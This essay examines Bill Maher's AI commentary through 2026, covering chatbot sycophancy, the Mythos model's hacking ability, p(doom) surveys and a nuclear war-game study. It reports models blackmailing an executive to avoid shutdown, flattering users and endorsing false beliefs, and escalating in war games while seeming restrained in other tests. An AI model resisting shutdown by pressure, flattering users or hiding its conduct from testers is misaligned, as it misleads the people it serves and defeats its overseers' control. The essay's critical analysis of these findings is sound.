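A week later, on 8 August, Maher again devoted his closing editorial to AI. He said people now ask a chatbot instead of reading, and that it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong but always flatters them. In his example, somebody asks whether it's safe to drink lumpy milk and is told that this is a "great question". He also cited the fitness watch that says you smashed it, the cash machine that sets off fireworks on your birthday, and the language app that calls you unstoppable for learning to say please in Spanish. He asked why people couldn't go five minutes without hearing how great they were from "the toaster". He blamed an "extremely needy" public and compared the products to the yes-men around Trump. Fox News' *Bill Maher slams AI for 'a-- kissing' its human users* gives the fullest account.

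AI researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Praising a stupid question is a mild form. Sycophancy does more harm when a chatbot endorses a false belief or a bad plan because the user seems attached to it.

Maher was partly right to blame the public. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, and people often rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. But the companies choose to train on those ratings, and they can correct for the bias that results. In April 2025, a little over three months before the editorial, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

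Such corrections work at least in part, since extra training can make a chatbot less sycophantic. But that doesn't show how much the leading chatbots of 2026 still flatter their users.

In the second half of the editorial, Maher returned to romance with a harsher argument than in February, when he had said the chatbot appealed to women because men were disappointing. He now asked why anyone would listen to a human being with "needs and thoughts different than yours" when everything else in life was "set on worship". InsideHook's *Bill Maher and Guests Talked Caitlin Clark and AI Flattery* quotes the same passage. He called AI companions "the perfect hooker" for a generation too afraid to talk to a real one. He singled out a female chatbot from Musk's company as the worst flatterer, two years after telling Musk he was a genius.

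He supported this with a survey in which 80 percent of Generation Z, roughly people born between 1997 and 2012, were open to marrying an AI. Fox News gives its source as "Joy AI", which is probably Joi AI, a company that sells chatbot companions. Such a company has a commercial reason to publish a high number, and people can tell a survey they are open to an idea without committing to anything. Maher's argument about worship doesn't depend on the figure and would have been better without it.

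### Tristan Harris, March 2026

Harris returned on 20 March 2026, apparently for his sixth visit, to promote "The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist", a film in which he appears. He said he wanted to find common ground between optimists and pessimists about AI, but most of what he told Maher was pessimistic, and this time it was largely about money and power.

Harris described a future in which "five companies" hold all the wealth in the economy. He asked what would happen when AI, rather than human labour, produced America's entire output. He answered with the "intelligence curse", an idea modelled on the curse of oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't depend on its people's work or taxes, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. If AI companies produced the wealth, governments might likewise neglect their people while putting more and more money into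 technology. "This is heading towards an anti-human future," Harris said, as InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the “Anti-Human Future”* reports.

The argument assumes both that AI would do nearly all paid work and that a handful of companies would keep the profits, which may not happen together. If many firms could offer similar AI, competition would push prices down and much of the gain would go to customers. Even then, people who had lost their wages would have little to spend and little power to strike, so the warning about governments could be right even if the one about five companies is wrong. Maher had asked Kurzweil this sort of question about jobs, but InsideHook mentions no challenge to Harris on either point.

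Maher and Harris discussed a study of AI and nuclear war, then asked whether anyone in the studio audience was comfortable with where the technology was going, and nobody was. The audience had just listened to Harris, so its response is weak evidence of wider public opinion, but the exchange shows that Maher sided with him. Harris wanted public understanding of the technology, international limits on certain kinds of AI, and much more regulation. Musk had also called for a regulator when he appeared on the show in 2023.

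The guests had changed more than the proposed remedy. Musk and Kurzweil had a stake in building AI, as did Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who was interviewed in September 2024. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, nobody who ran an AI company was the interview guest. Harris was the guest twice. Maher had never argued much with people who warned about AI, and had put his hardest questions to Kurzweil, who was optimistic about it. He now had few guests who might argue the other side.

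The March episode, which aired the month before he called for a halt to AI, ended with his editorial against hot takes. He said that if God had wanted people to have an opinion on everything, "he wouldn't have given us the shrug emoji".

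## Maher's call to halt AI in April 2026, and what he has said since

On 17 April 2026, four weeks after Tristan Harris's March visit, Maher used the last New Rule to call for a halt to AI. He said that when the people making it are scared of it, it's time to "shut the whole thing down" until somebody can work out what is going on. His earlier editorials on AI had been about how people use chatbots, but in this one he questioned whether companies should be building the technology at all.

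He wrote on X afterwards that he had considered doing the piece without jokes, "something I've never done here in 23 years", because he felt this issue was so different from any other he had covered. He kept some jokes in, according to LateNighter (2026).

Maher argued that AI development should stop until people understand what they have built. He said AI is made by about five people who are afraid of it, "couldn't correctly read a social cue" between them, and are gambling with the whole species. He called their programs "geniuses" but also "psychopaths", because they can calculate but have no conscience to make them hesitate. He added that nobody seems to have planned for what happens once the programs can outthink people. TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders* has the fullest quotations.

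Maher calls these men sociopaths and also relies on them as witnesses. He can reasonably do both, because people who profit from a product have no obvious reason to say it could kill everyone, so their warnings carry some weight. But they also gain from exaggerating, as Jonah Goldberg told Maher in June 2025, and a product that could end the world sounds powerful. So it matters whether anyone outside the companies has checked their claims.

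### Claude Mythos and who got it

The editorial was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced on 7 April and decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking ability. In tests, Mythos found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers didn't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw, in an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

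In TV Insider's *Bill Maher Takes Bold Stance on AI With Dire Warning*, Maher says that Anthropic was holding Mythos back because a program trained to fix software flaws also knows "how to do the hacking". He was right about why Anthropic held it back, but wrong that Mythos was trained specifically to fix flaws. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model whose hacking skill comes from its ability to write code and reason. This is somewhat more worrying than Maher's version, because any company that builds a model good enough at programming may also get one that is good at hacking.

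He also said that Anthropic would give Mythos to "40 big companies", such as Apple, Amazon and J.P. Morgan, whom he called "the good guys". All three were among the launch partners, but so was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. The number 40 referred to a further group of organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maher may have taken the figure from the press, since Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* had also referred to more than 40 of the biggest tech companies. The real total was about 50 organisations, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's terms restricted the organisations to security work.

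Two outside opinions support Anthropic's account of the danger. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, found Mythos more capable than its predecessors. It could carry out a multi-stage attack when testers told it to and gave it access to a network. The software developer Simon Willison supported limiting access to the model in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

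But this was evidence that people could use Mythos to break into computer systems. Maher also warned of extinction, and the system card gives much less support for that. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low and called Mythos its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaved most as its makers intended. It also wrote that Mythos's rare lapses could be very concerning, and that Anthropic's current methods could easily fail to prevent a catastrophe with much more advanced systems. A company's judgment of its own product deserves some skepticism, but the warning about more advanced systems is close to what worried Maher.

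Anthropic released a model with this level of ability to the public on 9 June, less than eight weeks after the editorial. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes the model, Fable 5, as the first of its tier that anyone could use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos share an underlying model, but that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. The US government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and the updated Mythos 5, according to a notice from Anthropic. The directive applied to particular models, whereas Maher wanted the whole industry to stop. By October Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified.

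### The 20 percent

Maher said that people were playing around with "a 20% chance of extinction", and compared it to Trump's odds of beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. The number comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. According to *P(doom)* (2026), a blog summary of the clip that looks machine-generated, Maher gave the whole range, but he dwelt on the upper end.

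Other people's estimates vary widely. Among AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy's is 99 percent and Yann LeCun's is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The best evidence of researchers' views in general is a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Different groups answered three different versions of the question, all of which counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity along with extinction.

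| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Twenty percent is not far from the average answer, but a minority with very high estimates pulls that average up. The typical researcher said 5 or 10 percent. Between 41 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, said at least 10 percent, so Hinton is at the pessimistic end of his field, but many others are there too.

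Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. Who answers also matters. The audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), presumably because worried people go to such events. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent from all causes, with AI accounting for about 3 points of it, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports. Some critics object to dwelling on these numbers at all, arguing in Scientific American's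 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

These are all educated guesses, and Maher presented one man's guess as if it were a known fact about the technology. His argument still mostly holds, because even a 5 percent chance of extinction would be far more than any government would accept from a power station.

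The survey gives less support to a halt. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35 percent of researchers chose slower than the current speed, 38 percent chose faster and 27 percent chose no change. Stopping wasn't an option. Hinton had opposed the pause proposed in 2023. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, but that prohibition would still let companies develop other kinds of AI.

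### The makers and their fears

Maher said that Elon Musk "may've lost it on a few things" but had been the smartest on AI, and quoted warnings Musk had given years earlier. In July 2017, Musk told American governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that regulating it only after something went wrong would be too late. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, he said that he was very close to the cutting edge in AI and that it "scares the hell out of me."

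Musk's fear may well be sincere, but he is an awkward person to cite in support of a halt because he runs an AI company. He concluded that if other people were going to build AI, he had better build it too. This is the main practical problem with Maher's proposal. Several people who fear AI are building it because they expect their rivals to carry on, so a halt would have to bind all of them at once. Anthropic seems to agree. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, the company was calling in June for a synchronised worldwide mechanism to slow the most advanced AI, while preparing for a possible stock market listing. Maher didn't say who would enforce his halt, or how it would apply to China.

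A statement from May 2023 is more recent evidence of fear than Musk's speeches. Hinton, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei signed the statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes it in full.

LateNighter lists Maher's "five guys" as Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hinton and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Hinton doesn't belong on the list, since he has left Google and doesn't run an AI company.

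### AI in war games

As evidence that AI has no conscience, Maher said that in war games "they choose the nuclear option far more than humans do". He probably had in mind *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study that Kenneth Payne of King's College London had published two months earlier. In it, three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then announced an action and chose its real one, which could be different, so it could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

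Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 percent of the games. Using the weapons was less common but still frequent, as these shares of each model's games show.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

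The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Perhaps the most alarming result is that no model made a concession in over 300 turns, even when it was losing and had eight ways to give ground.

Payne had no human players, so his experiment can't show that AI goes nuclear "far more than humans do". But he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. This is some evidence for Maher's comparison, though it concerns aggression in general. It isn't fair to compare the models with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, because nobody dies in a war game and people might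 also be reckless in one.

Maher's explanation, that the programs "can only calculate", fits the results less well. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons, and it lost all of those games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time, while describing its strikes as strictly limited to military targets. Payne found this concern for the ethics of war throughout its reasoning. Such language doesn't show that the model has a conscience, and it didn't prevent the strikes. The result is still worrying, but for a different reason than Maher's. A model that looks restrained in one test may be ruthless in another, so a safety tester who tries only one kind of scenario could easily clear a dangerous model.

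According to *P(doom)*, Maher also said that models would resort to blackmail to protect themselves, and he mocked the idea that people can simply unplug AI, which had consoled him in May 2025. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that put 16 leading models in fictional office scenarios, some did blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down.

### What Maher left out

Jerry Coyne, a biologist who often posts Maher's editorials on his blog, thought Maher gave AI "overly short shrift" and neglected its productive uses (Why Evolution Is True's *Bill Maher's new rule* (2026)). InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI* was more favorable and singled out his warning about "selling your humanity for bar tricks". Maher's examples were writing emails and making an obscene picture of SpongeBob with Stephen Hawking. He said he had thought AI would have "figured out cancer by now".

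It hasn't, but Coyne is right that "bar tricks" is a poor description. One of his readers mentioned AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Another reader brought up David Fajgenbaum, a doctor who survived a rare disease thanks to a drug meant for something else, and who now uses AI to search for other existing drugs that could be used in new ways. Mythos is also a good example, since the organisations with access to it had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June, according to Anthropic. Somebody still has to check and fix those flaws, but criminals could have used them.

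None of this shows that AI is safe. A technology can cure diseases and still be too dangerous to keep developing, so the question is how much risk the benefits are worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of doom a well-meaning planner should accept, at most, in return for faster economic growth. Maher avoided the question by leaving out most of the benefits, which made it seem that very little would be lost by stopping. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whom TheWrap quotes as another critic of AI, had suggested a way to keep many of those benefits. He wanted companies to build separate tools for purposes such as curing diseases or national security, and to stop trying to build one system that is smarter than people at everything.

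Maher's description of the tech leaders as "on the spectrum sociopaths" also deserved an objection, though TheWrap and TV Insider both quote it without comment. It conflates autism, which can make social cues hard to read, with sociopathy, which means not caring about others. Maher didn't need the insult, because if it is wrong for five unelected people to take this gamble for everybody, it is wrong whatever their personalities.

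### From a halt to faith in regulators

About two weeks after the editorial, Maher discussed it on "Club Random" with the actress Lisa Kudrow, whose sitcom "The Comeback" had just done a season about a show written by AI. Maher had spent years warning that Trump would not concede an election. He now told Kudrow that AI was more important than Trump or nuclear weapons and that he was "more scared of it than anything", according to TheWrap's *Bill Maher Explains His Fears Surrounding AI*.

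He was more careful this time, giving Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent. He also acknowledged AI's medical benefits, if only to set up a joke that it would probably cure him of some terrible disease and a year later the robots would "nuke the world because, in their computation, we are the problem". Kudrow thought people should keep AI as a tool and supervise it, and also asked, "But what are you going to do?"

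In early June, Maher addressed an editorial to new graduates, some of whom had been booing commencement speakers for praising AI. He said that everybody wants "the good parts of AI", such as medical discoveries and clean energy, but that most people will never use it for those, and that for them it was "a lobotomy with a monthly fee". He told the graduates to "fight for humans" and make sure that machines didn't completely replace them. Coyne complained in *Bill Maher's New Rule* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) that Maher never explained what this would involve, and that the jokes obscured whatever serious message he had.

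Coyne has a point. Maher gave the graduates a slogan, whereas in April he had at least made a definite demand, even if he didn't say how to meet it. He also said that only about 35 percent of graduates get a job in their field. Even if that's true, it isn't evidence about AI unless the figure used to be much higher. The editorial was really a return to his older complaint that people let machines do their thinking. That complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

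In late October, hours after Trump attacked him in a 1,300-word post, Maher called the president "way less" of a threat than liberals think (Welch, 2026, *Bill Maher Says Trump Is 'Way Less' of a Threat*). That fits how he had ranked the dangers of Trump and AI in the spring. But his tone on AI had changed. On Overtime on 23 October, he said people would have to take regulation "on faith from certain people".

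If he meant the heads of the AI companies, this contradicts what he said in April, when he wouldn't trust them with his personal data. If he meant officials or independent scientists, his position is reasonable, since most voters can't judge whether a model is safe any more than they can inspect a bridge. But the companies hold much of the knowledge regulators need. Anthropic itself decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release and, two months later, that Fable 5 was safe enough. Outside testers such as the AI Security Institute reduce how much people have to take on trust, but before a release they can test only what a company lets them see.
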